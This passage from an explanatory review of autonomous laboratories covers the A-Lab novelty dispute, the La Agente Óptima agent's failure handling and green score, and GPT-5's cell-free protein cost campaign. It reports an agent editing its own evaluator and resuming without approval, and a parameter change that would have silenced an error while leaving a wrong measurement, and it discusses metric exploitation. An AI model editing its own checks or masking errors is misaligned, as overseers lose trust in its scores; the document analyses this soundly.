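| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | KMn₃O₆, whose fit missed major peaks |
| The group fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| There was no evidence that the metals were ordered as predicted | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, which matched a known disordered compound |
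| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

All but one of the 36 had at least one of these faults, and many had two or three. The critics' estimate that two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered materials comes from the 24 cases without evidence of order.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of its targets as predicted: CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. They found the diffraction evidence convincing only for the first. Other researchers had published all three between 2021 and 2023, so the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Google DeepMind, which contributed some of the calculations behind the targets, had worked from a 2021 copy of the ICSD, so its predictions included materials that other people later made. The critics agreed that this counted as a success for the predictions.

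The critics had worse data than the A-Lab's group because they reconstructed the diffraction patterns from published images. They did not refit all 43 patterns or present their fits as definitive. They also said that other routes might still produce the predicted ordered compounds. Their evidence is enough to show that the 2023 paper had not established any new material. It is weaker support for their claim that, in at least 40 of the 43 cases, the data could be read as showing that the A-Lab had failed to make its target.

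### One compound: Mg₃NiO₄

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion. The Materials Project predicted an ordered compound with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The A-Lab failed to make it, but the group reported success after regrinding the powder and heating it again.

The ordering of magnesium and nickel in the predicted crystal should produce an extra peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern lacks it. The structure file the group published with the paper also differs from the prediction, because it has the two metals sharing the same sites.

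The spacing of the atoms shows what the powder probably was. In a disordered mixture of two similar crystals, the length of the repeating unit, a, usually changes in a straight line with composition. If x is nickel's share of the metal atoms, then

a(x) = (1 − x) × a(MgO) + x × a(NiO)

The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms long in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide. The group's file gives 4.2031 for the new powder, so

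x = (4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, so x is 0.25. The measurement therefore fits a disordered mixture of the two oxides in the proportions that went into the furnace. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades, and the corrected supplement cites a 1992 study of the series.

The published evidence leaves little doubt about what was in the crucible. The group counted it as a success because they accepted a disordered version of the predicted compound if it had the right composition. Under the critics' stricter rule, the product was a known material and the predicted compound had not formed.

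### Why a good fit is not enough

Leeman and colleagues trace many of the errors to looking only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis, which psychologists call a positive testing strategy. They argue that before claiming a new compound, a chemist should try to explain the pattern with everything else that might be in the sample, including leftover ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements and known relatives of the target.

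For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab group's fit left several diffraction peaks unexplained. The critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were starting materials. In their fit, the disordered version of the target made up only 21% of the sample. At that yield, the A-Lab would have had to keep searching even if its rule had accepted disordered products.

The A-Lab considered known compounds, since its first neural network could choose them, but the second stage fitted the phases the network had named. The published method describes no competing fit that leaves out the target. Without that comparison, a tolerable match to the target looks like confirmation.

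The measure of fit made this worse. *AutoXRD* (2026), a study of language-model agents for diffraction analysis, gives the usual formula:

Rwp = 100 × √[ Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ wy² ]

At each angle, y is the measured intensity, ŷ is the calculated intensity, and w is a weight that gives more influence to precise readings. A lower Rwp means a closer match. During training, the A-Lab's fitting network received a reward whenever it reduced Rwp and a penalty for crashing the fitting software or taking too many steps without improvement.

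Rwp averages over the whole pattern, but the evidence for a new material may lie in one small peak. Take a constructed example in which a scan records a million X-ray counts and the fit has an Rwp of 10%. The ordered model predicts a small extra peak that adds 50 counts at each of 10 points, on a background of 400. The sample has no such peak. If the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the counts, each weight is 1/y, and the mistake adds

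10 × 50² / 400 = 62.5

to a sum that already stands at 10,000. Rwp rises from 10.00% to 10.03%. Yet the missing peak should have contained 500 counts, about eight times the random noise in that part of the scan, so a crystallographer who looked at the plot would notice that it was absent.

*AutoXRD* warns that no single index of fit can establish that a structure is correct. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), which describes an agent for automating Rietveld refinement, adds that a wrong model can score well on the standard metric and a correct one can score badly. Expert crystallographers rely on looking at the plotted pattern, which is a large part of why refinement has been hard to automate.

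Szymanski and colleagues also trained the A-Lab's fitting network on a narrow dataset of eight patterns from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered the correct proportions. This is a fair test of whether the network can measure amounts when it has the right list of phases, but it doesn't test whether the network can detect a wrong list.

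### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Ceder also accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the software fitted patterns like a novice, but it doesn't address the complaint about novelty, because a material from 1986 would not be new even if the software had fitted its pattern perfectly.

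The correction came on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after publication. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the A-Lab's 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis. The total was 40 rather than 41 because the group had removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had included in the training data by mistake. The new success rate was 36 out of 57, or 63%. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 full successes the critics had examined.

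In the corrected text, Szymanski and colleagues describe a much better test than the original. For each pattern, they checked whether any known phase other than the target could account for the peaks. If one could, they compared the fits with and without the target. They counted a success only if they could fit the pattern satisfactorily with the target but not without it. In the four inconclusive cases, the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known phases.

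The correction also changed the meaning of "novel". The group wrote that the original claims were "subject to misinterpretation" and that by "novel" it had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The 2023 paper does contain that narrower definition, but the same sentence adds that, to the best of the group's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. Readers who took "novel" to mean new to science had therefore understood the paper correctly. The corrected version removes the figure of 52 and states that many of the targets have earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions.

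### What remains in dispute

The two sides count 36 successes or three in the same samples because they are testing for different things. The manual analysis tests whether the target is present, and the corrected paper states that a partly disordered version counts. A disordered material known since the 1980s can therefore pass. To prove that a material is new, the group would also have to show that the sample differs from everything already known, and for most of these targets the proposed difference was the ordering of the metals.

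The group defends its rule by arguing that database calculations cannot represent a fraction of an atom, so anyone who works from them has to accept some disorder in the product. This makes sense if the goal is to learn whether a predicted composition will form a certain type of crystal. Leeman and colleagues refuse to treat the ordered and disordered forms as equivalent because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. A compound chosen for the calculated properties of its ordered form might not have them in its disordered form.

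The correction supports the critics on novelty. Its new supplement contains a table of earlier literature for every target. Of the 42 targets that the group made or may have made, including the four inconclusive cases and the two finished by hand, the table lists a report of the same or a related material for 38. That leaves four candidates for a new material: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The critics had found the original diffraction evidence inadequate for all four. CaNi(PO₃)₄ has almost the same predicted pattern as a known nickel phosphate, so a chemist would need other evidence, such as elemental analysis or neutron diffraction, to show that the product contained calcium.

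The same table casts doubt on the success rate as a measure of how well the A-Lab makes new compounds. The group made or may have made 38 of the 44 targets with an earlier report, but only four of the 13 without one. The comparison is rough, because the group may have searched the literature harder for its successes, and some of the "related" materials are not very close. Compounds that nobody has made may also be harder to make. Even so, a 63% success rate is unlikely on a list of genuinely new compounds.

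The amount of each target is also still uncertain. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many of the samples contained prominent by-products, and a target can be present without making up half of the powder. They maintain that their software usually identified the main phase correctly, which the search relied on, but they did not claim to have confirmed that each of the 36 targets passed the 50% threshold.

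### A faulty criterion or an exploited one

The A-Lab's main flaw existed before the first experiment, in the list of targets and the rule that accepted disordered versions of them. Any recipe that produced the known disordered material would have counted as a success, however the laboratory had chosen it. Most of what went wrong was therefore not metric exploitation, because it did not depend on which recipes the search settled on.

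The search also contributed little to the total. In the original count, 35 of the 41 successes came from recipes based on published ones, and only six from the later rounds, in which ARROWS3 used the measured results. Stopping at the first recipe to pass 50% favours readings that are too high, as any selection on noise does, but this can't explain why known materials were reported as new. The search that the supplement describes in most detail produced CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 43 compounds in which the critics found no significant problem. If the search had been exploiting errors in the analysis, its results should have been among the worst.

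The fitting network is a better candidate, because it had learned to reduce a flawed score, Rwp, and could change the spacing of the atoms by up to 10% before the software reset the value. The spacings in magnesium oxide and nickel oxide differ by only 1%, so the network could have stretched the wrong crystal until it matched. But a network that had learned to exploit Rwp should have produced fits that looked good, and half of the fits that the critics examined were visibly bad. It seems more likely that the network was not very good at fitting.

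The closest thing to exploitation was in the choice of targets. The screening program looked for crystals that were stable and missing from the ICSD. An ordered version of a known disordered compound is likely to pass both tests, because its chemistry is known to work and its exact structure is not in the catalogue. Screening a large database this way therefore accumulates mistakes about novelty, much as picking the highest of 20 readings favors those with upward errors. However, the program did not learn from its results or adapt to the flaw, so it let these mistakes through without searching for them.

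There is no sign of deliberate gaming by the software. The programs worked with phases, energies and weight fractions, and none was designed to discover something new to science. The researchers set that aim when they chose the targets and claimed to have achieved it when they wrote the paper. The A-Lab is best described as a case of a misspecified success criterion, made worse by unreliable measurement and by a claim that went beyond what the criterion could show.

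### Checking before and after publication

The problems reached print even though *Nature* had sent the original paper to reviewers. Palgrave found them by reading the published fits, which was possible because the group had released its refined patterns and structure files. These files also allowed the critics to notice that some of the structures were not the predicted ones. This openness made review after publication work, but the review was slow, and corrections do not reach every copy of a claim. The PubMed Central version of the corrected paper still has a one-sentence summary with the claim that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

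Leeman and colleagues worry that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse its samples. Checking only the compounds it claims to have made could take less work. The A-Lab tested 355 recipes but claimed only 41 compounds, so a specialist could have let the loop run and checked those 41 patterns before publication. The group's later re-analysis was of this kind, and it did not influence the A-Lab's choice of experiments. But checking only at the end would not correct a search that had already gone in the wrong direction because of a false reading.

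Later work addresses the problem of testing only one explanation for a diffraction pattern. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that fits several competing explanations to the same pattern. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 solid-state syntheses, kept a person in the process. Software identified the phases and fitted the patterns, and a diffraction specialist then validated every result, including against alternative phases. The study's published example is a lithium garnet with a purity of 91.4%, and the fit identifies the other 8.6% as two by-products.

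## Failed measurements scored as bad results: an agent on two laboratory platforms

The A-Lab's faults mostly made results look better than they were. A laboratory can also record a good condition as a bad one. This error is harder to catch because the search then avoids that condition and never takes the measurement that would correct the record. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a case in enough detail to follow step by step.

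La Agente Óptima is a laboratory agent made of several language models. One model talks to the operator and interprets results. Another writes a Python program that runs the campaign, and a separate service does the Bayesian optimisation, so the language models don't usually choose the experiments. The program's rules stay the same from one experiment to the next and people can read them, but a bad rule affects every experiment until someone notices it.

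The group tested the agent on two physical platforms. RAISE mixes liquids and photographs droplets of them, and RoboChem-Flex is the low-cost flow reactor that Pilon's group built.

### The search for 65 degrees

The contact angle is the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets the surface it sits on. It is small if the liquid spreads out, and 180° if the surface repels the liquid completely. The operator asked for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle of 65°, give or take 1°. The agent could try mixtures with up to 60% ethanol. After each small block of experiments, it had to wait for permission to continue, an arrangement known as an approval gate.

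The agent chose two starting mixtures from the literature, and their angles measured 71.4° and 72.7°. Two suggestions from the optimiser brought the best angle down to 70.3°, and the operator approved ten more suggestions.

One of the ten suggestions called for 60% ethanol. RAISE could not make this mixture because, with two stock solutions, it could only guarantee half the concentration of each. The operator had not told the agent about this limit. The program recorded the rejected mixture as 180°. The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, and none beat 70.3°.

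The operator then explained the limit and approved a new campaign with a maximum of 50% ethanol, starting from the 13 valid readings and leaving out the false one. Within two experiments the search had moved to 32% ethanol and reached 68.6°. This is the best evidence that the false reading had been holding the search back. The ethanol limit changed at the same time, but lowering it from 60% to 50% is unlikely to have moved the search from below 20% to 32%.

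The program still contained the 180° rule. In the next five experiments, two mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best found so far, returned no angle, and the program recorded 180° for both. The experimentalist traced the failures to a backlight that had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the image software could not find the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this during the campaign, but RAISE did return the error message "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment", which the program could have acted on.

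### How one false reading spreads

A constructed example with two readings shows why a single false reading of 180° is so damaging. Suppose the surrogate model predicts 71° everywhere before it has data. Its first two readings are a true 71° at 10% ethanol and a false 180° at 60%. The example concerns the model's prediction at 35%, halfway between them.

A Gaussian process needs a formula for the similarity between two conditions. A common one, for conditions d percentage points apart, is

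k(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If ℓ is 20 points, k(25) is 0.458 and k(50) is 0.044. With negligible noise, each reading gets the weight

w = k(25) / [1 + k(50)] = 0.458 / 1.044 ≈ 0.44

The prediction is the starting value plus the weighted departures from it:

μ(35) = 71 + 0.44 × (71 − 71) + 0.44 × (180 − 71) ≈ 119°

Without the false reading, the prediction would be 71°. With it, the model places the mixture 54° from the target instead of 6°, although nobody has tested anything within 25 points of that mixture. Even if ℓ is only 10 points, the false reading adds about 5°, which is more than the RAISE session's total improvement. The real model had more readings and two ingredients, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its predictions.

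Many programs rescale the readings before fitting the model by dividing them by their standard deviation, which can add to the problem. Thirteen readings near 71° and one of 180° have a standard deviation of about 29°, so a real improvement of 3° shrinks to about 0.1 and is easy to mistake for noise.

### The repair and the final 67.8°

The agent found the fault while reviewing the results in a read-only step. It identified the 180° rule, which its own programming model had written, and proposed a third campaign that kept all 18 distinct valid readings. Under the new rule, the program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and then drop the suggestion without recording a value. The operator approved the restart, and five more experiments brought the best angle to 68.1°. No measurement failed in those five experiments, so they did not test the new rule.

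Time was running out, and the operator allowed one last experiment, which the agent chose itself. It kept the SDS near the best level found so far and raised the ethanol to the 50% limit, which gave 67.8°. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65°, and recommended repeating the measurement before changing the formulation.

The approval gates limited how many experiments could run between reviews and gave the operator a say in each repair. They didn't stop the faulty rule, because the operator approved a block of ten experiments and later a block of five while the rule was in force. Someone can approve "ten more runs" without having read how the program handles a failure.

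The size of the improvement from the last repair is less clear. RAISE had measured one mixture three times, at 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a spread of 2.2°. The improvement from 68.6° to 68.1° after the restart is much smaller than that spread, as is the improvement from the final experiment. The agent had these repeat measurements in its records but did not use them in its analysis.

### Retrying, leaving out and modelling failures

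The right remedy depends on why the experiment failed. Retrying makes sense for the camera failures, since the same mixture would probably give a reading once the droplet's outline was visible. Retrying is useless for a mixture the robot cannot make. At least the operator knew about that limit, and the simple remedy was to remove those mixtures from the search space.

Often nobody knows the limits in advance. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compared ways of handling failures in that situation. The more elaborate ones train two models. The first predicts the objective from successful experiments only, and the second estimates the probability that a condition will work at all. One way to combine them is to multiply the usual acquisition score, α(x), by that probability:

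α′(x) = α(x) × P(works | x)

A condition with a score of 10 and a 30% chance of working gets 3, so it ranks below one with a score of 6 and a 90% chance, which gets 5.4. A failure makes the software less likely to test a region but doesn't change the predicted result there.

Hickman and colleagues ran each of 11 strategies 100 times on four two-dimensional test problems and ranked them by how quickly they approached the best answer. One popular shortcut replaces each failure with the worst value seen so far. Only 3 to 9% of its experiments failed, but its average rank was between 5.9 and 7.5. A strategy that considered only conditions with at least a 50% estimated chance of working did better, with an average rank between 4.1 and 5.0. The shortcut did worst when the best answer lay close to a region of failures, because penalizing the failures also made the conditions near them look worse.

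On RAISE, even that shortcut would have had a much milder effect than a false reading of 180°. If the false reading in the constructed example were 74°, the prediction at 35% ethanol would be about 72° instead of 119°.

Leaving failures out altogether has a different weakness. The surrogate model does not change after a failure, so the software kept suggesting the same condition, and 63 to 94% of experiments on the same test problems failed. The new rule on RAISE could cause the same problem. If a mixture failed three times for a lasting reason and was dropped, the next suggestion might be almost identical. The problem largely disappears when the software picks from a list and cannot repeat a choice. In a simulated search through 270 possible drug molecules, leaving failures out found the best one after testing 7.6% of the list, which was as good as any other strategy.

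These tests treat failure as a fixed property of the condition, but a failure caused by a shifted backlight isn't one. A feasibility model trained on the camera failures would have learned to avoid good mixtures, though it would have done less harm than the 180° rule. The laboratory first has to find out what kind of failure occurred, and it can't do that from the score alone. Möller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and want agents to have access to camera images and the state of the equipment.

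Their own computational campaigns didn't handle failures consistently. In a search for cobalt catalysts, eight of 14 calculations failed and the program gave each a heavy penalty. In seven of the eight, the software had not found a stable shape for the molecule, which is little evidence of how good a catalyst it would be. The optimiser then drew eight of its ten suggestions from the only family of molecules that had produced a result. Möller and colleagues call this the correct response. It is a sensible way to get calculations that finish, but as a search for good catalysts it has the same flaw as the first RAISE campaign.

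### A yield of zero marked as a pass

On RoboChem-Flex, the agent optimised a reaction that uses light to attach a trifluoromethyl group, which contains three fluorine atoms, to another molecule. The platform measured yield with fluorine NMR, in which fluorine atoms in different chemical surroundings give peaks at different positions. The product's peak should appear near −58 parts per million (ppm). As with the chromatographic yields discussed earlier, software had to find the right peak and convert its area into an amount.

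The first attempt failed because the instrument rejected the measurement time of 1.64 seconds. The agent changed it to 1.6 seconds, which the error message listed as valid. The operator then noticed that 1.64 seconds was correct for fluorine, but the request did not specify a fluorine measurement, so the instrument had used its default. The agent's repair would have removed the error message but left the wrong measurement in place, and every run might then have reported no product. The agent was not solely to blame, since the operator's original file didn't name the fluorine setting and the agent had suggested checking the default.

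With the right setting, the first experiment returned a yield of zero, and the analysis software marked it as a pass. The zero could mean that the reaction made no product or that the software had missed the peak. At the operator's request, the agent downloaded the raw spectrum and confirmed that the instrument had run the intended fluorine measurement. It found one large peak at −76.5 ppm. The strongest signal where the product should have been was less than 4% of that height and looked like background. The zero was therefore probably correct, although the spectrum can't show why the reaction failed.

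The operator had also told the agent that it could stop the campaign after five or six zeros in a row, and the agent set the limit at five. A long run of zeros is more likely to come from a broken instrument than from five bad recipes. But the rule never took effect, even when something went wrong later in the campaign and five successive results were 54.5%, 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. All five had passed the analysis, and the program gave them to the optimiser. The technician then advised discarding everything from the start of that period, and the campaign resumed with fresh stock solutions. A limit on consecutive zeros misses an intermittent fault. A limit of three zeros in any five runs would have caught this one, and regularly repeating a known reaction might have too.

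Retries worked well on this platform. The analysis software rejected any product peak wider than 0.2 ppm, and the program kept rejected readings out of the dataset. One recipe gave a rejected reading of 25%, then an accepted reading of 48.5% on the second attempt. Another gave rejected readings of 27% and 26%. The agent advised against a third attempt, but the operator asked for one, and it gave an accepted reading of 45.1%. If the program had accepted the first readings, two of the best recipes would have scored little more than half as high.

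Retrying until a run passes can bias the results if high readings are more likely to pass. Here the test was peak width, with a limit set in advance, which is much safer than retrying until the yield looks right. But the readings that passed were also the high ones, and the laboratory didn't repeat them.

### The agent's green score

The operator wanted a high yield first and environmentally friendly conditions second, and left the agent to define the second objective. It produced a "green score":

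G = 100 × [1 − (c + a + o + p) / 4]

The letters c, a and o stand for the amounts of catalyst, trifluoroacetic anhydride (the source of the trifluoromethyl group) and oxidant. Each runs from 0 at the smallest permitted amount to 1 at the largest. The last term, p, is the light level multiplied by the reaction time on a similar scale. The optimiser then maximised roughly

(yield / 100)^0.8 × (G / 100)^0.2

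The program calculates G from the settings, so no experiment can show that G is wrong. The calculation also leaves out solvent and yield. Two runs scored a perfect 100 with yields of 11.6% and 15.2%, meaning most of the starting material did not become product.

Möller and colleagues also calculated reaction mass efficiency, a standard measure of material use that divides the mass of product by the mass of everything put in except solvent. The best run under the combined objective had a green score of 82.5 and a mass efficiency of 18.0%. After the operator dropped the green score and asked for yield alone, the best run had a lower green score, 74.4, but a higher mass efficiency, 19.6%. The green score was a proxy, and it ranked the two runs in the opposite order to the standard measure. People can make this mistake without an agent, and the group notes that people had designed similar scores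 for earlier campaigns on the platform.

### The technician's check and other fixed limits

A remote agent can't see whether a vial contains the right liquid. On RoboChem-Flex, a program called RoBridge connects the agent to the robot and requires a person to check. The agent proposes a layout of vials. A technician logs in at the robot's computer with a name and PIN, corrects the layout to match what is in the machine, and confirms it. RoBridge does not start a campaign without this confirmation, and nobody can give it over the network.

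RoBridge also checks each proposed experiment against the hardware. The operator had asked for light levels anywhere from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings, and the agent took the correct list from RoBridge. RoBridge allows only one campaign at a time. If the same fault stops the robot twice in a row, RoBridge waits for a person instead of restarting. It records every change of state in a log where each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so later tampering can be detected.

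These limits are stronger than instructions to the agent because they run in software the agent doesn't control. But they mostly protect the equipment and the people near it. The technician certifies what is in the vials at the start, which doesn't guarantee that the solutions will still be good several days later. RoBridge also can't check whether a yield of zero is correct.

### Comparing the agent with a human-directed campaign

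Möller and colleagues compared the agent's campaign with an earlier one on the same reaction and platform, apparently the 71% campaign that Pilon and colleagues published. They call the earlier campaign "human-directed", but a Bayesian optimiser chose most of its experiments too. People set up the campaign, supervised it and decided when to stop.

| | Agent | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments counted | 23 | 50 |
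| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Experiments with zero yield | 2 | 27 |
| Starting material used | 1.50 mmol | 3.80 mmol |
| Reagents and solvent | €98 | €230 |
| Electricity | €4 | €3 |
| Language models | €101 | none |
| Total cost | €203 | €233 |

The human-directed campaign was also ahead at equal spending. After 18 experiments, which used €98 of reagents and solvent, it had reached 63.9%. That result came from its initial spread of experiments rather than from the optimiser, so luck may have played a part. The group does not claim that either method searches better, and it is right not to, because it compared only one pair of campaigns and their search spaces differed.

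The difference in length partly reflects when each campaign stopped. After finding its best recipe, the human-directed campaign ran another 21 experiments elsewhere to look for a better one. The two campaigns also had different secondary goals. The human-directed one rewarded short reaction times, and its best recipe took two minutes, compared with 14 for the agent's. The agent's recipe used less reagent and had a mass efficiency of 19.6%, compared with 15.3%.

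The agent's campaign cost about €30 (13%) less in total, but the costs cover only the 23 experiments in the final record. Möller and colleagues say that seven further runs are missing from it. At the average of €4.26 each for reagents and solvent, those seven would cancel out the saving. The conversation published with the paper suggests that at least ten runs are missing, three with peaks that were too wide and seven that the technician ruled out. The human-directed campaign may also have had unrecorded runs. Neither total includes the operators' time, and the agent's campaign took 69 messages from its operators.

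### An agent that repairs its own evaluator

On RAISE, the agent had to wait for approval before changing how the program scored a failure. It had more freedom in a purely computational search for molecules that could be used in lasers. The evaluator in that search was a program that assembled each molecule, ran quantum-chemical calculations and turned the results into scores. Partway through the campaign, a configuration mismatch broke the evaluator. The agent diagnosed the problem, edited the program, tested the change and resumed the search without human intervention.

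In another computational campaign, the agent stopped the search after four evaluations in a row failed. It later found that the software was set up to use an unavailable graphics processor, and edited the code to use an ordinary processor. It mentioned the edit in the files it prepared for anyone repeating the work.

This freedom is useful, since a campaign that breaks at night doesn't have to wait until morning to be fixed. There is no sign that either edit was an attempt to raise the scores. But while an agent that only chooses experiments can exploit only the flaws already in the objective, one that can also edit the evaluator can introduce new flaws, which the search will then exploit.

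It doesn't need a motive to do so. The 180° rule and the change to 1.6 seconds were both ordinary attempts to keep a campaign running, and both would pass a test that checks only whether the program crashes. Such a test can't show that a score still means what it did before the edit. If the agent makes the edit, chooses the test and judges the outcome, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed at all three steps.

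A set of reference cases that the agent cannot change would provide a better check. The laser campaign already had one for assembly. The user had supplied 1,129 correctly assembled molecules, and the agent's method reproduced all of them. A laboratory could do the same for scores by running the old and new versions of the evaluator on stored results and asking a person to approve any difference. If the old version no longer runs, the laboratory could compare the new scores with those the old version gave before it broke. On a physical platform, the stored results could be raw spectra or photographs of droplets, so the check would use no material.

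## GPT-5 and the cost of cell-free protein

La Agente Óptima used a language model to set up its campaigns and a separate optimiser to choose most of the experiments. In a campaign that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments itself, without a separate optimiser, and robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory ran them. The objective was the cost of making one gram of a fluorescent test protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues report a cost of $422 in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

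### Making protein without cells

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break open cells, in this case *E. coli* bacteria, and keep the liquid from inside, called the lysate. It still contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA encoding the protein they want, along with amino acids, nucleotides (the building blocks of RNA), salts, a buffer and a source of energy. An enzyme copies the DNA into RNA, and ribosomes read the RNA and assemble the protein. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that researchers can get results the same day, but that the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

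The test protein, sfGFP, is an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so an instrument can estimate how much a reaction has made. The $698 baseline comes from Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. They tested 1,231 recipes and found one that makes 2.4 grams of sfGFP per litre. Its reagents (everything except the lysate and DNA) cost $143 per litre, compared with $4,535 for those in the older mixture they used as a standard.

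### Six rounds and 480 plates

The robots ran 20-microlitre reactions in plastic plates with 384 wells each. GPT-5 specified 78 recipes per plate, and the robots made four copies of each. The other wells held controls and known amounts of purified sfGFP. After about 20 hours, an instrument measured the fluorescence, software converted it to grams per litre, and GPT-5 used the results to design more plates.

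| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the extra reagents it had suggested, and bought those on sale |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, switched to a new plasmid (the ring of DNA carrying the gene) and improved the lysate |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, the Olsen preprint and much more data |
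| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

In early notebook entries on its results, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave inconsistent measurements. On some plates, the standard deviation across copies was more than 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff had to find the cause at the bench. They diluted several solutions so that the dispenser could handle them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical figure fell to 17%.

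The published counts of plates and recipes disagree. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in their results. The plates in the table also add up to 480, but the recipes add up to 28,008. In their discussion, they give more than 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points, and OpenAI's announcement used the larger plate and recipe counts. With 312 experimental wells per plate, 480 plates would supply 149,760 data points and 580 would supply about 181,000, so the data-point count fits the smaller plate count. The larger counts may include plates outside the six rounds, but nobody has published an explanation. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cost per gram.

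### Where the 40% comes from

The objective is a ratio:

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

The baseline recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams at $422 per gram, so a litre must have cost about $1,283. The cost per litre fell by about 23%, while the protein per litre rose by 27%. The lower cost per litre alone would have reduced the cost per gram only to about $535, and the higher yield alone only to about $551.

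Smith and colleagues also report that reagents alone fell from $60 to $26 per gram. If the $26 refers to the same recipe, the cost per litre splits up as follows:

| | Baseline | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents | $143 | $79 |
| Lysate and DNA | $1,533 | $1,204 |
| Total | $1,676 | $1,283 |

At least part of the reagent saving came from reducing the nucleotides, the most expensive group of reagents in Olsen's early recipes. The baseline contains about 9.5 millimoles of nucleotides per litre, and the new recipe contains 1.4.

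But most of the saving per litre, $329 out of $393, came from using less lysate and DNA. Lysate fell from 30% of the reaction volume to 25%, and the DNA concentration fell from 8.7 to 5 nanomolar. These were standard settings in Ginkgo's protocol, and the robots added the same amounts to every well. An example design in the published software, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, lists reagents and water but not lysate or DNA, so GPT-5 apparently could not vary them.

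The six best recipes in the paper all cost between $1,279 and $1,307 per litre, and $1,204 of that was fixed. Even free reagents would have made the cheapest recipe only 6% cheaper, so almost the only way left to lower the cost per gram was to make more protein. By the end of the campaign, minimising dollars per gram was therefore nearly the same as maximising the green light used to measure the protein.

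Fixing those amounts probably made the objective safer. A recipe that makes little protein can still score well on cost per gram if it is cheap enough. For example, a hypothetical mixture that costs $300 and makes 0.8 grams of protein per litre would score $375 per gram and beat the real winner, but a user would need almost four times the volume for the same amount of protein.

### Prices and exclusions

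Smith and colleagues used Olsen's unit prices for lysate, DNA and reagents, and the price of the largest retail pack for any reagent Olsen had not priced. Using the same prices for both recipes is sensible, because a cheaper supplier then can't make one recipe look better than the other. But they also priced Ginkgo's lysate the same as Olsen's, although Ginkgo had grown its bacteria differently and improved the preparation during the campaign. The $422 therefore excludes any extra cost of making the better lysate.

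The figure covers only ingredients, leaving out labour, robots, plastic plates, the use of GPT-5 and the purification of the protein. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, rightly warns that it is not a full manufacturing cost. Buntz also contrasts it with costs of $55 and $36 per gram from Olsen's preprint, but those cover only reagents, which cost $26 per gram in the new recipe.

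The gap between ingredient cost and selling price is much larger. Ginkgo Bioworks sells the mixture as its *CFPS Economy kit* for $90, apparently for one millilitre, with a stated yield of over one gram per litre. At one gram per litre, a buyer would pay $90,000 per gram and would still have to supply the DNA.

### From plates to tubes

GPT-5 searched for recipes in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. They grouped the best plate recipes by composition, picked cheap ones from different groups and retested them in the tubes and in larger 96-well plates.

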